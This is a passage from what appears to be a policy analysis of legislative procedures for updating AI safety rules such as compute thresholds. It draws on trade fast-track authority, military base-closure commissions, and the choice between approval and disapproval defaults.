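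Committees have more say in the "mock markup". The Senate Finance Committee and the House Ways and Means Committee each debate and amend an unofficial draft of the bill, much as they would a real one, often with administration officials in the room. They send the result to the president, who decides what to put in the official bill. The practice isn't in any statute, but it dates from the first agreement under the 1974 act, and both committees say they expect presidents to respect it.

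The president doesn't have to accept the committees' amendments. In 2006 the Finance Committee unanimously backed an amendment to the bill for an agreement with Oman. The Bush administration left it out, arguing that the law allowed only provisions "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the agreement, and the bill passed anyway. The mock markup failed in a different way with the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which replaced NAFTA. Negotiators revised the text substantially after its first release, and the committees held no mock markup on the new version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022). Mock markups seem to work when a president needs the committee's votes. An AI law that bans amendments should therefore require an early round of revision instead of relying on custom.

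### Seventeen agreements and three lapses

Congress has approved 17 trade agreements under the 1974 procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority* (2024) records the votes since 1985.

| Agreement | Year of vote | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Round | 1979 | 395–7 | 90–4 |
| Israel | 1985 | 422–0 | Voice vote |
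| Canada | 1988 | 366–40 | 83–9 |
| NAFTA | 1993 | 234–200 | 61–38 |
| Uruguay Round | 1994 | 288–146 | 76–24 |
| Singapore | 2003 | 272–155 | 66–32 |
| Chile | 2003 | 270–156 | 65–32 |
| Australia | 2004 | 314–109 | 80–16 |
| Morocco | 2004 | 323–99 | 85–13 (Senate's own bill) |
| Central America and Dominican Republic | 2005 | 217–215 | 55–45 |
| Bahrain | 2005 | 327–95 | Unanimous consent |
| Oman | 2006 | 221–205 | 62–32 |
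| Peru | 2007 | 285–132 | 77–18 |
| Colombia | 2011 | 262–167 | 66–33 |
| Panama | 2011 | 300–129 | 77–22 |
| South Korea | 2011 | 278–151 | 83–15 |
| United States-Mexico-Canada | 2019–20 | 385–41 | 89–10 |

Only the Central American agreement passed the Senate with fewer than 60 votes, so by a simple count the debate limit was necessary in only one of 17 cases. That count probably understates the limit's importance, because some senators who eventually voted yes might first have joined a filibuster to win changes. The ban on amendments may have mattered more. The Central American bill passed the House by two votes, and almost any amendment could have eliminated that majority.

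Congress has eventually approved every agreement that a president submitted under the procedure, but presidents choose when to submit and can hold back an agreement that looks likely to lose, as happened with the Trans-Pacific Partnership.

Renewing the authority has been harder than using it. It lapsed from April 1994 to August 2002, from July 2007 to June 2015, and again on July 1, 2021. The House rejected a renewal in 1998 by 243 votes to 180, then approved the 2002 renewal by 215 to 212 and the 2015 one by 218 to 208. A renewal covers agreements nobody has seen yet, and it reopens old disputes over what trade deals should require on labour and the environment. The Congressional Research Service reported in December 2022 that the Biden administration had not asked Congress to renew the authority, which was still lapsed when the Service updated its list of votes in November 2024.

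Between April 1994 and November 2024, presidents lacked the authority almost two thirds of the time. An AI fast track with an expiry date could easily lapse too, and reviving it would take an ordinary bill, which would face all the obstacles the fast track was meant to avoid. Expiry gives Congress a regular chance to set new conditions, but a law can require a review every few years while keeping the procedure in force.

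### How the House stopped the clock on Colombia

On April 8, 2008, President George W. Bush sent Congress the bill for a trade agreement with Colombia that the two countries had signed in November 2006. The administration and the committees still disagreed over several issues, and the committees had held no mock markup. Party leaders introduced the bill as the law required, which started the fast-track deadlines.

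Two days later the House voted 224 to 195 for House Resolution 1092, which suspended section 151's deadlines for committee and floor action, and its privileged motion to take the bill up, for this bill alone. The ban on amendments stayed in force, but it hardly mattered without a guaranteed vote. Supporters of the resolution said the House could still consider the bill in the ordinary way, but it never did. The agreement passed in October 2011, after President Obama submitted it again.

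The House broke no law, because a fast track has only the force of a chamber rule. The Trade Act recognises "the constitutional right of either House to change the rules" at any time. The resolution needed only a simple majority in the House, without the agreement of the Senate or the president. It still ended the guarantee for Congress as a whole, because a bill that one chamber need not vote on may never become law.

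The Senate would have found this harder. A Senate resolution to suspend the fast track can be filibustered, so it generally needs 60 votes to reach a decision. The 2015 law also lets the Senate withdraw the procedure on its own, but only if the Finance Committee starts the process and 60 senators agree, on the first attempt, to consider it. An older method, which Congress has never used, requires both chambers to pass resolutions within 60 days of each other. A Senate majority can also reinterpret the rules by setting a precedent, as it did in 2025 when it went against its parliamentarian's advice on the Congressional Review Act, a fast track for cancelling agency rules.

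A fast track therefore restrains a Senate minority much more than a House majority. Under an AI law with a fast track, 41 senators probably couldn't stop a vote on a new threshold, but a House majority that disliked the proposal could quickly cancel the House's vote.

### Why the commitment usually holds

The House often departs from these procedures. A scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service studied 27 resolutions eligible for a fast track in the House. All 27 reached the floor, but only two did so under the terms in the statute. The House usually writes its own terms for trade bills too, allowing much less than 20 hours of debate while keeping the ban on amendments. Most of these changes make the vote more convenient, but in the Colombia case the House used the same power to avoid voting.

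A chamber can do this whenever it likes, so the legal scholar Aaron-Andrew Bruhl asked in *Using Statutes to Set Legislative Rules* (2003) why the rules are put in a statute at all. One reason is that a statute can tie the procedure to a wider bargain. In trade, the president accepts Congress's goals and consultation duties in return for a prompt vote. Two long-time observers, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, say the procedure's real power lies in this "underlying political compact" and call its statutory guarantees "technically quite fragile". By that standard, both sides broke the bargain in 2008, since Bush sent the Colombia bill before the committees were ready.

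Concern for its reputation also discourages Congress from cancelling fast-track votes on trade. Trading partners make concessions because they expect a vote, and a Congress that often cancelled votes would get worse deals. A domestic AI rule has no close equivalent to these partners. If Congress drops the vote, companies that would gain from the change will complain, but those that would lose will be grateful. Reputation would therefore protect a fast track for tightening AI rules less than it protects the one for trade.

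Party leaders' interests may matter most. In *Exceptions to the Rule* (2017), the political scientist Molly Reynolds examined about 160 procedures that protect particular measures from a Senate filibuster, and argued that majorities create them when they expect their party to benefit. A procedure created for that reason is at risk once a different majority takes over. *The Purposes of Framework Legislation* (2005), by the legal scholar Elizabeth Garrett, treats precommitment as only one of several reasons for framework laws, which can also shift power within Congress. Drafters of an AI fast track should expect some later leaders to want to get rid of it.

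The remaining deterrent is that members must break the commitment in public. To stop the Colombia vote, 224 members had to go on record, whereas a committee chair can block an ordinary bill without anyone voting. Going on record carries a political risk, but it can be small. House Democrats, who led the move, gained seats that November. A vote to cancel a decision on AI safety might be more embarrassing, especially after an accident, but few voters would notice in a quiet year.

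### Drafting the procedure for an AI rule

The most important choice is how narrowly to define the measure that gets the fast vote. About half of the fast tracks in the House manual specify the measure's exact text, with blanks for details such as a date. Others are looser, such as a fisheries law that covers any resolution "the effect of which" is to block certain agreements, which could include one that does so only indirectly. Because a trade agreement can require changes to many laws at once, trade bills may contain whatever is "strictly necessary or appropriate", and in practice the committees decide what that means.

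A resolution setting an AI threshold doesn't need flexible wording. The statute could define an eligible resolution as one whose entire text reads: "Congress approves a compute threshold of ____ operations, as proposed on ____." Any extra clause, such as one cancelling state AI laws, would disqualify it. Fixed wording is also easier to enforce, because anyone can check whether a resolution matches it. If members dispute whether a measure qualifies, the presiding officer has to rule, and the Congressional Research Service notes that House presiding officers have been reluctant to judge questions that go beyond floor procedure.

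Besides fixing the resolution's wording, the statute has to limit the number that can go in the blank. A threshold of 10^40 operations would in effect repeal the law, because no developer could reach it. A threshold of 10^15, which one advanced chip can perform in about a second, would cover almost anyone who trains a model. The statute could, for example, require the new number to be within a factor of 100 of the figure in force. If that figure were 10^26, the resolution could set any threshold from 10^24 to 10^28. A later resolution could go further, but only after another vote.

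Changes to the counting rule or the list of reportable incidents need more words, so the statute can't print them in advance. It can instead limit each resolution to changing a specified paragraph. Two other limits in the reorganisation statute are worth copying. Each plan had to cover one "logically consistent subject matter", and no more than three plans could be before Congress at a time, which kept a president from overloading the committees. Congress could vote separately on each new item for the incident list, so members could reject one and keep the others without amendments that the two chambers would have to reconcile.

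The same statute sensibly let the president correct mistakes by revising a plan during its first 60 days, as long as no committee had voted to send it to the floor. An AI law could give the official or commission that makes a proposal a similar period to revise it, and require a written answer to any change a committee recommends. Hearings could then lead to changes in the proposal even though members can't amend the resolution.

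A one-line resolution needs less time than 45 days of session in committee and 20 hours of debate. A Senate trade bill from July 2026, S. 5081, would give a joint committee 30 days to review a tariff the president proposes and Congress another 30 to approve it, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. An AI fast track could use similar limits. It should count calendar days, leaving out long recesses, so the vote's timing is roughly predictable. It should also provide for leaders to reintroduce an unfinished resolution when a new Congress meets. Otherwise opponents could defeat a proposal that arrives late in an election year by waiting until January.

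## Using a commission to draft the package: military base closures and the attempts to copy them

A fast track guarantees a vote on a proposal, but somebody still has to write the proposal. In trade, the president does. Sometimes Congress trusts neither the executive nor its own members with the job, and it may then give the drafting to a commission. The example lawmakers usually copy is Base Realignment and Closure, or BRAC, which Congress used five times between 1988 and 2005 to close military bases. (A realignment moves units or jobs from one base to another.)

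### Why Congress could not close a base

Until the 1970s, the Defense Department closed bases largely as it saw fit. In the 1960s it announced 954 realignments and completed all but two, according to the law review article *Running for Cover* (Brito 2010). Members of Congress whose districts lost bases objected, and by 1977 Congress had passed a law requiring the department to give notice of each closure it was considering and study the environmental effects. Opponents could sue over the study, force the department to do another, and then sue over that one. The department closed no major bases for more than a decade.

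Most members of Congress agreed that the country had too many bases. In *The Limits of Delegation*, a Cato Institute article, the political scientist Kenneth Mayer calls their problem a "collective dilemma". The savings from a closure are spread across all taxpayers while the loss falls on one district, so each member defends the local base and nobody gains much by attacking it. Mayer gives the example of a dairy farm that the Naval Academy opened in 1911 after contaminated milk gave its students typhoid. When the navy tried to close the farm in 1965, Congress passed a law to stop it. The ban lasted until 1998, although the navy had concluded that buying milk commercially would save $260,000 a year.

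Members also feared that the Pentagon would use closures to punish its critics. In 1986, when Congress asked for budget cuts, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger proposed closing three bases, each in the district of a prominent Democrat. Dick Armey, a Texas Republican with no base in his own district, proposed a commission the following year. The House narrowly rejected his first version, which let the secretary pick among the commission's recommendations. The version that passed in 1988 required the secretary to accept all of them or none.

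### The procedure, step by step

A 1990 law expanded the procedure, and all the later rounds followed that law, with some amendments. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* describes how the procedure worked in the 1990s.

The Pentagon began by publishing a plan of the forces it expected to need, including the number of army divisions and aircraft carriers, and the criteria it would use to choose which bases to close. Of the eight criteria used in 1991, four concerned military value, one concerned costs and savings, and three concerned the effects on local communities and the environment. The public could comment on the criteria, and Congress could reject them, before anyone had named a base. This order made it harder for the department to choose a base for political reasons and find a justification afterwards.

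The defense secretary then sent the commission a list of proposed closures and realignments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the list and how the Pentagon had arrived at it. In 1988 the commission had drawn up the list itself, and one of its members, former senator Thomas Eagleton, accused the navy of "stonewalling". Making the Pentagon draft the list probably got more information out of it, because it had to defend its choices.

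The commission had eight members in the 1990s and nine in 2005, because Congress wanted to avoid tied votes. The president nominated them after consulting the leaders of both parties in Congress, and the Senate confirmed them. The law limited how many staff could come from the Pentagon. The commissions of the 1990s worked only in years without a federal election. Hearings were open to the public so that affected communities could challenge the Pentagon's figures.

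The commission could change only recommendations that "deviated substantially" from the force plan or the criteria. Adding a base to the list was harder than removing one. According to the BRAC Commission's *The 2005 Base Closure and Realignment Process*, an addition required notice to the secretary, a public hearing, a visit by at least two commissioners, and seven of nine votes. These rules protected communities from surprise additions, but also made the commission more likely to shorten the Pentagon's list than to lengthen it.

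The president could accept the commission's list or return it once with objections. If the president also rejected the revised list, the round ended. No president ever sent a list back. Because the president could not remove individual bases from the list, he had little to offer a member of Congress in return for a vote on something else.

Congress then had 45 days, not counting long recesses, to reject the whole list by joint resolution. If it did nothing, the closures went ahead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015), the statute fixed the resolution's exact text, removed it from committee after 20 days, and limited debate to two hours in each chamber. Members could not strike their own base from the list or trade votes to save each other's. A president who had just approved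 the list would almost certainly veto the resolution, so in practice opponents needed two thirds of each chamber.

After that, the Pentagon had two years to start the closures and six years to finish them. Congress had exempted the commission from the Administrative Procedure Act, restricted lawsuits and, from the second round on, provided money in advance. Opponents could therefore no longer use the methods they had relied on since 1977. Senator Arlen Specter sued to save the Philadelphia naval shipyard and argued the case himself before the Supreme Court, but lost.

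Specter had voted to create the commission that closed the shipyard, and his home state praised him for fighting the closure. Brito thinks this political cover may have been the most important part of the design. Members of Congress first voted to close unneeded bases in general, which was popular. They could then protest loudly against closing their own base without putting the closures at risk. Senator Phil Gramm of Texas, who helped start the process, imagined his voters saying that he "got whipped, but it was like the Alamo".

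### Five rounds

| Round | Major closures the Pentagon proposed | Bases the commission considered adding | Major bases closed | Vote to reject the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | The commission wrote the list | – | 16 | House, 43–381 |
| 1991 | 30 | 35 | 26 | House, 60–364 |
| 1993 | 31 | 72 | 28 | Senate, 12–83 |
| 1995 | 33 | 36 | 27 | House, 75–343 |
| 2005 | 33 | 8 | 24 | House, 85–324 |

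After a decade without a major closure, the first four commission rounds closed 97 major bases and affected 451 installations in all (Lockwood 2002, *Military Base Closures*). No attempt to reject a list came close to passing, but the share of House members voting to reject rose with each vote, from 10 percent in 1989 to 21 percent in 2005.

The commissions changed the Pentagon's lists. By Brito's account, they removed four bases in 1991, nine in 1993 and five in 1995, when they also added three. Sources count "major" bases differently, so the figures do not add up exactly. The fullest record is from 2005. Of the Pentagon's 190 recommendations, the BRAC Commission (2005) approved 119 unchanged and 45 with amendments, significantly modified 13 and rejected 13. It therefore altered or rejected 37 percent of them, but significantly modified or rejected only 14 percent. It also added five of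 its own. Later studies found that politics influenced some of the changes in earlier rounds.

The first round was quick. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci appointed the commission in May 1988, before it had any legal power. Congress passed the law in October, and the commission reported 66 days later. The 1991 round took three and a half months from the Pentagon's list to the House vote. The 2005 list took six months to become final, but the Pentagon had spent two and a half years preparing it.

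The bases closed, but how much money this saved is less certain. The 1988 commission expected to save $693.6 million a year, according to the BRAC Commission's *Previous Base Closure Rounds* (1995), and the Pentagon expected $3.1 billion a year from the 1993 round. The Pentagon later put the combined savings from all five rounds at $12 billion a year. GAO audited that figure in 2022 and thought it was probably no longer valid, partly because the Pentagon had not kept complete records. The Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) reports that the five rounds had cost $64.5 billion by 2020, about 50 percent more than the commissions had estimated.

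Most of the trouble came from the 2005 round. GAO's *Military Bases* (2013) found that the cost of carrying it out grew from $21 billion to about $35 billion. Construction costs alone rose from $13.2 billion to $24.5 billion, compared with less than $7 billion for the four earlier rounds combined. The estimated cost of computer systems for one recommendation rose from $31 million to more than $190 million. In 2012 GAO calculated that the round's expected value over 20 years had fallen by 72 percent, though the yearly savings had fallen by less than 10 percent. Total savings had still passed the initial costs by 2017, according to *Another BRAC Now*, an article that argues for a further round.

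Earlier rounds had cut spare capacity as the Cold War ended, but the 2005 round took place during two wars, and the Pentagon used it to reorganise the armed forces. A Pentagon official later admitted that the department had deliberately used the process to renew its buildings. The department combined as many as 837 separate closures and moves into those 190 recommendations, often without giving the cost of each. The commission made some recommendations depend on later events, so Congress's 45 days ran out before anyone knew what would happen or what it would cost.

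A package that nobody can amend will attract items that could not pass alone. For example, a commission for AI rules could put a change that a large developer wants into a long list of technical updates. The statute should therefore require a separate explanation and cost estimate for each item, and forbid items whose content depends on a later decision.

Secret information could also delay a commission on AI rules, as it did the base-closure commission in 2005. The law gave the Pentagon seven days to hand over the data behind its list, but much of the material took five weeks because officials first had to check it for secrets. The commission had only about four months for its review. Evidence about what an AI model can do may also be secret, because it could help attackers or reveal a company's methods. Commissioners and some of their staff would need security clearances before the review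 began.

### Why Congress refused more rounds

President Clinton damaged the process in 1995. The commission had voted to close two large air force maintenance centres, McClellan in California and Kelly in Texas. Closing them would have eliminated about 23,000 civilian jobs in two states that mattered in the next presidential election. Clinton could save the centres only by rejecting the whole list. He approved it but announced a plan to keep most of the jobs where they were by giving the work to private contractors. Many members of Congress thought he had cheated. Congress let the list stand, but in 1997, 1998 and 1999 it refused the Pentagon's requests for new rounds of closures.

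Members also found it easier to refuse because they had less to gain from further closures. The 1988 to 1995 rounds had already closed the most obviously useless bases, and the budget was moving into surplus. When Congress finally authorised the 2005 round, it allowed a handover to contractors only where the commission had recommended one.

Congress lost interest again because of that round's cost. The Pentagon asked for another in every budget from 2013 to 2018, and Congress refused every time, often adding a ban to its yearly defence bills. In 2017 the Pentagon said that 19 percent of its infrastructure was surplus, but GAO judged its analysis too inaccurate to give Congress a reasonable estimate. As of May 2025, the Pentagon had not asked again.

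Congress never stopped a round partway through, but it declined to start another. This required no action because each authorisation, like those for trade agreements, covered a limited period. If a president found a way around one awkward recommendation, an AI commission could lose the support it needed for renewal.

### Four copies that failed

By the early 1990s, legislators had proposed BRAC-style commissions for Medicare, campaign finance, Amtrak stations and other issues. None had much effect. Four later attempts were more serious, but all failed before Congress had to vote on a package.

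The closest copy was a commission on veterans' hospitals and clinics. A 2018 law told the Department of Veterans Affairs to propose which buildings to close, replace or build, and created a nine-member commission to review the list before it went to the president and Congress. The department published its proposals in March 2022, so senators could see which hospitals in their states were at risk before the commission had any members. That June, a bipartisan group of senators, including the chair of the Veterans' Affairs Committee, announced that they would not support confirming the nominees. The Senate never voted on them, so the commission could not begin work. The law limited Congress's power to block the final list by delay, but it did not stop the Senate from blocking the commission by never voting on its members.

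The Independent Payment Advisory Board never had any members either, because no president nominated anyone to it. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created it to restrain spending on Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. If spending per person grew faster than a target, the board would have to propose cuts, which would take effect unless Congress passed an alternative that saved as much. If the board failed to propose cuts, the health secretary would have to do so, but growth stayed below the target and no proposal was ever required. Opponents called it a rationing board, although the law forbade it to ration care. Congress repealed the board through ordinary legislation in 2018.

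The 2010 fiscal commission, usually known as Simpson-Bowles after its two chairs, had no guaranteed vote in Congress. A bill to create a commission with such a vote won only 53 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, and several of its cosponsors voted against it. President Obama then set up a commission by executive order, which cannot require Congress to vote. Twelve of its 18 members were sitting members of Congress, and it needed 14 votes to make a formal recommendation. Its plan to cut the deficit got only 11 votes. In 2012, the House rejected a budget based on the plan by 382 votes to 38.

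Unlike Simpson-Bowles, the deficit "super committee" of 2011 had legal force. Congress gave twelve of its members, six Democrats and six Republicans, about three and a half months to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. Seven votes would have sent a package to both chambers for a fast-track vote without amendments. If the committee failed, automatic spending cuts would follow, and these were meant to be unpleasant enough to make both parties compromise. The committee couldn't agree on taxes or on health and pension spending, and it gave up in November. Each party apparently preferred the automatic cuts to the other's terms, and the two parties later softened those cuts in budget deals.

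Brito was already sceptical of such budget commissions in 2010, writing that the proposals shared a commission and a quick vote with BRAC but lacked some of what had made it work. In his view, the quick vote would not have been enough without a default that put BRAC's list into effect if Congress did nothing. The lack of such a default partly explains why Simpson-Bowles failed, but not why the Medicare board and the veterans' commission did, since both had one and never got as far as using it.

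### What made base closure suitable

Mayer argues that Congress hands over more power when the question is narrower. BRAC worked because members already agreed that some bases had to close, and because the commission only had to compare similar things, such as the usefulness of two air force bases. A commission choosing between student aid and public transport has no common measure for comparing them, and Congress is unlikely to commit in advance to accepting its choice.

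In a commentary on federal spending, Brookings, a Washington research institute, adds the condition that the individual decisions must have nothing to do with the issues that divide the parties. Democrats and Republicans fought over closing a particular shipyard because of where it was, not because they held different principles about it. The federal budget fails this test because the parties disagree about how much the government should tax and spend. An earlier survey of commissions, Brookings (2018), also stressed agreement on the goal and careful rules for choosing members and turning their recommendations into law.

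Clear criteria let outsiders check the work. In 2005 the army scored 97 installations on 40 attributes and ranked them. People could dispute the weights, but a community could at least show when the army had its facts wrong. It was harder to check whether the 2005 round achieved its broader aims. GAO's *Military Bases* (2018) found that the Pentagon generally had not measured this.

### Testing AI rules against these conditions

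Agreement about the goal is the condition that AI safety rules meet least well. Everyone in the base debate at least said they wanted fewer bases. Speaker Johnson thinks AI companies can regulate themselves, while the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want binding government standards. A commission can't settle that dispute by examining evidence more carefully, and its members would probably divide much as the super committee did.

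A commission is more likely to succeed if its question is narrower. Members who voted for a law like the FRONTIER Act would have accepted its aim of covering the models that present catastrophic risk, so a commission could work on how much computation now produces a given ability. People would still disagree about how much risk is too much, but the statute's definition of catastrophic risk could settle some of that disagreement.

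Lowering a compute threshold resembles closing a base only partly in how it concentrates losses. Both put costs on a few and spread the benefit across the public. But AI companies are not spread across congressional districts as bases are, so a member from Ohio who votes for a stricter threshold does not lose a local employer and has little need of a commission to take the blame. Pressure is more likely to come through party leaders, donors and the industry's arguments about competition with China, and the political cover that helped Senator Specter would not protect members from that pressure.

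Loosening a rule, by contrast, benefits a few companies and puts the added risk on everyone else. BRAC was designed to stop a well-organised minority from blocking a change that benefits the public, so it offers much less protection when such a minority wants the change. A commission that proposed raising a rule's threshold would face little resistance in Congress even if its evidence were poor, because no district would have an obvious reason to object.

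The items on an AI list are also less alike than military bases. The Pentagon had an inventory of its bases, and the closure commission could compare one depot with another. A compute threshold, a counting rule and a list of reportable incidents can't be measured on a common scale. A statute can limit the list by naming the paragraphs an AI commission may change, but the items would still not be comparable. The commission would have to justify each change separately, and there would be less reason to force Congress to vote on them together.

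Setting criteria is a measurement problem as well as a political one. Estimates of efficiency gains vary so much that two honest commissions could choose very different thresholds. But BRAC's criterion of "military value" also left plenty of room for judgement, and commissioners still identified recommendations that did not fit the Pentagon's own force plan. An AI statute could require something similar, such as a published list of dangerous abilities, with the tests that detect each one and the smallest training run known to have produced it.

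The largest differences are that an AI commission could move rules in either direction and might have to act more often. Legislators who voted for BRAC did not have to worry that the commission would propose new bases. With an AI commission that had power to tighten and relax rules, senators on both sides would be creating something that might later work against them. BRAC also had just five rounds in 17 years, while an AI threshold could need a new decision every year or two. Brito concludes that the method works best the first time, before interest groups have learned to use it. By 1995, local governments and community groups in southern California were spending nearly $1 million to lobby the commission, and Illinois spent $3 million in 2005. AI developers already have experienced lobbyists. For frequent decisions, a closer model is a standing body such as the US Sentencing Commission,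 which can amend its guidelines every year.

### The case for trying it anyway

These objections are strong against a commission for AI policy in general but weaker against a small commission that maintains a few technical provisions. Supporters of the smaller commission can find considerable evidence for it in BRAC's record.

BRAC's main attraction is that it worked among people who did not trust each other. Democrats in 1988 thought a Republican Pentagon would close bases in their districts out of spite, and they had evidence for it. They agreed to closures anyway because the criteria were set before bases were chosen, outsiders checked the data, and nobody could alter the final list. The parties distrust each other in the same way on AI. Democrats doubt that Trump's Commerce Department would tighten a rule, and many Republicans suspect that a future Democratic one would use any discretion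 to regulate the whole industry. Neither side has to trust the department if a mixed commission reviews its proposals in public and Congress decides on them.

A commission also has to produce its recommendations by a set date. The BRAC commissions met their deadlines, and each of their lists led to closures. California's legislature, by contrast, can ignore the yearly report on its law's definitions. In 1997 GAO suggested that Congress use the 1990 base closure law as the starting point for any new round, and Congress did so for the 2005 round.

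Packaging changes together may even make it easier to tighten some rules and loosen others. Suppose 45 senators mainly want to cover efficient models below the compute threshold, and another 45 mainly want to exempt latecomers whose large training runs produce mediocre models. Neither a lower threshold nor the exemption would pass on its own, but together they could get 90 votes if each group wants its own half more than it dislikes the other. This is a better reason for an all-or-nothing vote than any comparison with military bases. It applies only where the changes are a trade, so the commission should have to show why two items belong in the same package and submit everything else separately.

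An AI version could divide the work as BRAC did. The federal AI testing centre would propose changes under published criteria. The commission would hold hearings and could alter a proposal only if it showed where the centre had departed from the criteria or the evidence. Altering a proposal should take the same number of votes whether the change tightens the rules or relaxes them. BRAC required seven of nine votes to add a base to the closure list, and an AI law that copied this requirement for stricter rules would make relaxing easier than tightening.

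The law also has to plan for empty seats on the commission, since two of the four copies failed because seats went unfilled. Carlucci avoided this in 1988 by choosing respected former members of Congress from both parties before the bill passed, so Congress knew whom it was trusting. An AI law could do the same, and could send the testing centre's proposal straight to Congress if the commission lacked enough members by a fixed date. Senators who refused to confirm anyone would then lose the commission's review but could not stop the vote that way.

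How commission members are appointed depends partly on what happens if Congress does nothing. In 1988 the Justice Department thought it might be unconstitutional for Congress to name some of the BRAC commissioners. If an AI commission only recommends changes that Congress must then pass, it is an advisory body, and congressional leaders could probably appoint its members directly, as they did for the super committee. If its package becomes law unless Congress objects, the members exercise legal power, and the president would probably have to nominate them and the Senate confirm them. Letting the package become law by default would therefore make the commission more dependent on nomination and confirmation, the step at which the Medicare board and the veterans' commission both failed.

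## Choosing what happens if the legislature does nothing

An update procedure must specify what happens to a proposed change if Congress neither passes nor rejects it. Under an approval default, the change takes effect only if Congress votes for it. Trade agreements work this way, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would treat new definitions the same way. Under a disapproval default, the change takes effect unless Congress votes against it, as with base closures.

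The default, meaning what happens if the legislature does nothing, usually matters more than the speed of the vote. A debate limit lowers the number of senators a measure needs from 60 to 51. The default determines which side has to find the votes, and often whether that side needs a majority or two thirds.

### Why Congress can't cancel a change by itself

Congress once had an easier way to object. Starting in 1932, it wrote "legislative vetoes" into statutes. These clauses let one chamber, both chambers or a committee cancel an official's decision without involving the president. By 1975, Congress had put 295 of them into 196 statutes.

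The case that ended them concerned Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student with a British passport who stayed in the United States after his visa ran out in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause him extreme hardship. The law let either chamber overrule such decisions, and in December 1975, days before the deadline, the House overruled the suspensions for Chadha and five other people. Members had no printed copy of the resolution and passed it without debate or a recorded vote.

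The Supreme Court struck down the veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). It held that the House had made law by changing Chadha's legal rights, and that the Constitution lets Congress make law only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president. The U.S. House of Representatives notes in its rules manual that the Court upheld rulings against the other kinds of legislative veto the same year.

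Congress then rewrote several of these statutes to require a joint resolution. It also reversed the default in the law on reorganising agencies. Previously, a president's plan took effect unless either chamber objected. Under the 1984 version, the plan was rejected unless both chambers approved it within 90 days of session.

If an AI law gives an agency wide powers and lets either chamber veto their use, a court could strike down the veto and leave the agency with its full powers. That happened in Chadha's case, where the Court removed the veto but left the attorney general's power to suspend deportations in place.

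### How many votes each side needs

A president who supports a change can veto a resolution of disapproval. Opponents then need two thirds of each chamber to override the veto. If every member votes, that is 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, so 146 representatives or 34 senators can save the change. If the change instead needs approval from both chambers, 218 representatives or half the Senate can block it, and the president can't override them.

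| Default | President's view of the change | Votes that let it take effect | Votes that stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | For | 218 representatives and 51 senators | 218 representatives or 50 senators |
| Approval | Against | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 146 representatives or 34 senators |
| Disapproval | For | 146 representatives or 34 senators | 290 representatives and 67 senators |
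| Disapproval | Against | 218 representatives or 50 senators | 218 representatives and 51 senators |

These figures assume that a fast track prevents a filibuster and that the vice president doesn't break a tie. Without a fast track, 41 senators could block either kind of resolution. Blocking an approval resolution would keep the existing rule in place, while blocking a disapproval resolution would let the proposed change take effect.

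Members of Congress have long known about this imbalance. In a 1988 debate on another statute, Representative Jack Brooks complained that a disapproval resolution would "allow as few as 34 Senators, working with one Chief Executive" to defeat the rest of Congress. Davis (2008), in *"Fast Track" Parliamentary Procedures of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act*, also gives the opposing view that the default gives presidents the flexibility they need while Congress keeps the last word. However, Congress cannot override a veto if more than a third of either chamber sides with the president.

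### Two proposals under four governments

Suppose an AI law sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and an independent commission proposes either lowering it to 10^25 or raising it to 10^27. Suppose also that Democrats want the lower figure and Republicans want the higher one, that each party votes as a bloc, and that presidents veto whatever they oppose.

| Who governs | Lower, approval default | Lower, disapproval default | Raise, approval default | Raise, disapproval default |
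|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats hold Congress and the presidency | Takes effect | Takes effect | Fails | Fails |
| Republicans hold both | Fails | Fails | Takes effect | Takes effect |
| Democratic Congress, Republican president | Fails by veto | Takes effect | Fails in Congress | Takes effect |
| Republican Congress, Democratic president | Fails in Congress | Takes effect | Fails by veto | Takes effect |

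When one party controls the whole government, the default makes no difference, but the fast track does because it stops the minority from filibustering. Under divided government, none of the commission's proposals take effect if the legislature must approve them, but all of them do if the legislature must vote to block them.

The United States will have a Democratic Congress and a Republican president from January 2027. Democrats have won 260 House seats, with two races uncalled (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators (Stevenson, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*) and up to 30 House Republicans. Trump has repeatedly talked of blocking the Democrats' agenda (Lotz 2026, *The new battle for Congress*).

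Under an approval default, this Congress could pass the cut to 10^25 on a fast track, but Trump could veto it. Under a disapproval default, the cut would take effect if Democrats did nothing, and Trump would have no measure to veto. The increase to 10^27 would fail in Congress under an approval default. Under a disapproval default, Democrats would have to pass a resolution to block it, and Republicans would have more than enough members in either chamber to sustain Trump's veto of that resolution.

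Real votes would split less neatly by party, since some Republicans, such as Hawley, want stricter AI rules. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute told Stevenson that coalitions large enough to override a Trump veto no longer looked inconceivable, especially on bills that return power to Congress. Trump may also choose not to veto a bill. Dorf (2026) points out in *What Can Congressional Democrats Accomplish While Trump Has a Veto?* that Trump let a bipartisan housing bill become law without his signature in 2026.

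The outcome also depends on who makes the proposals. If the Commerce Department made them, Congress would probably see only changes that Trump liked. If Congress then did nothing, a disapproval default would let his administration raise the threshold, while an approval default would stop it. A mixed commission might propose raising or lowering the threshold, but drafters can't assume that it would stay independent of the president. In The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court's 2025-2026 Regulatory Term* (2026), the law professor Emily Bremer expects *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of independent agencies, to reshape administrative law.

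An approval default is also biased toward looser rules, which the table doesn't show. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, so when deadlock leaves a compute threshold unchanged, the rule becomes looser without anyone proposing it.

### Changes that take effect unless Congress objects

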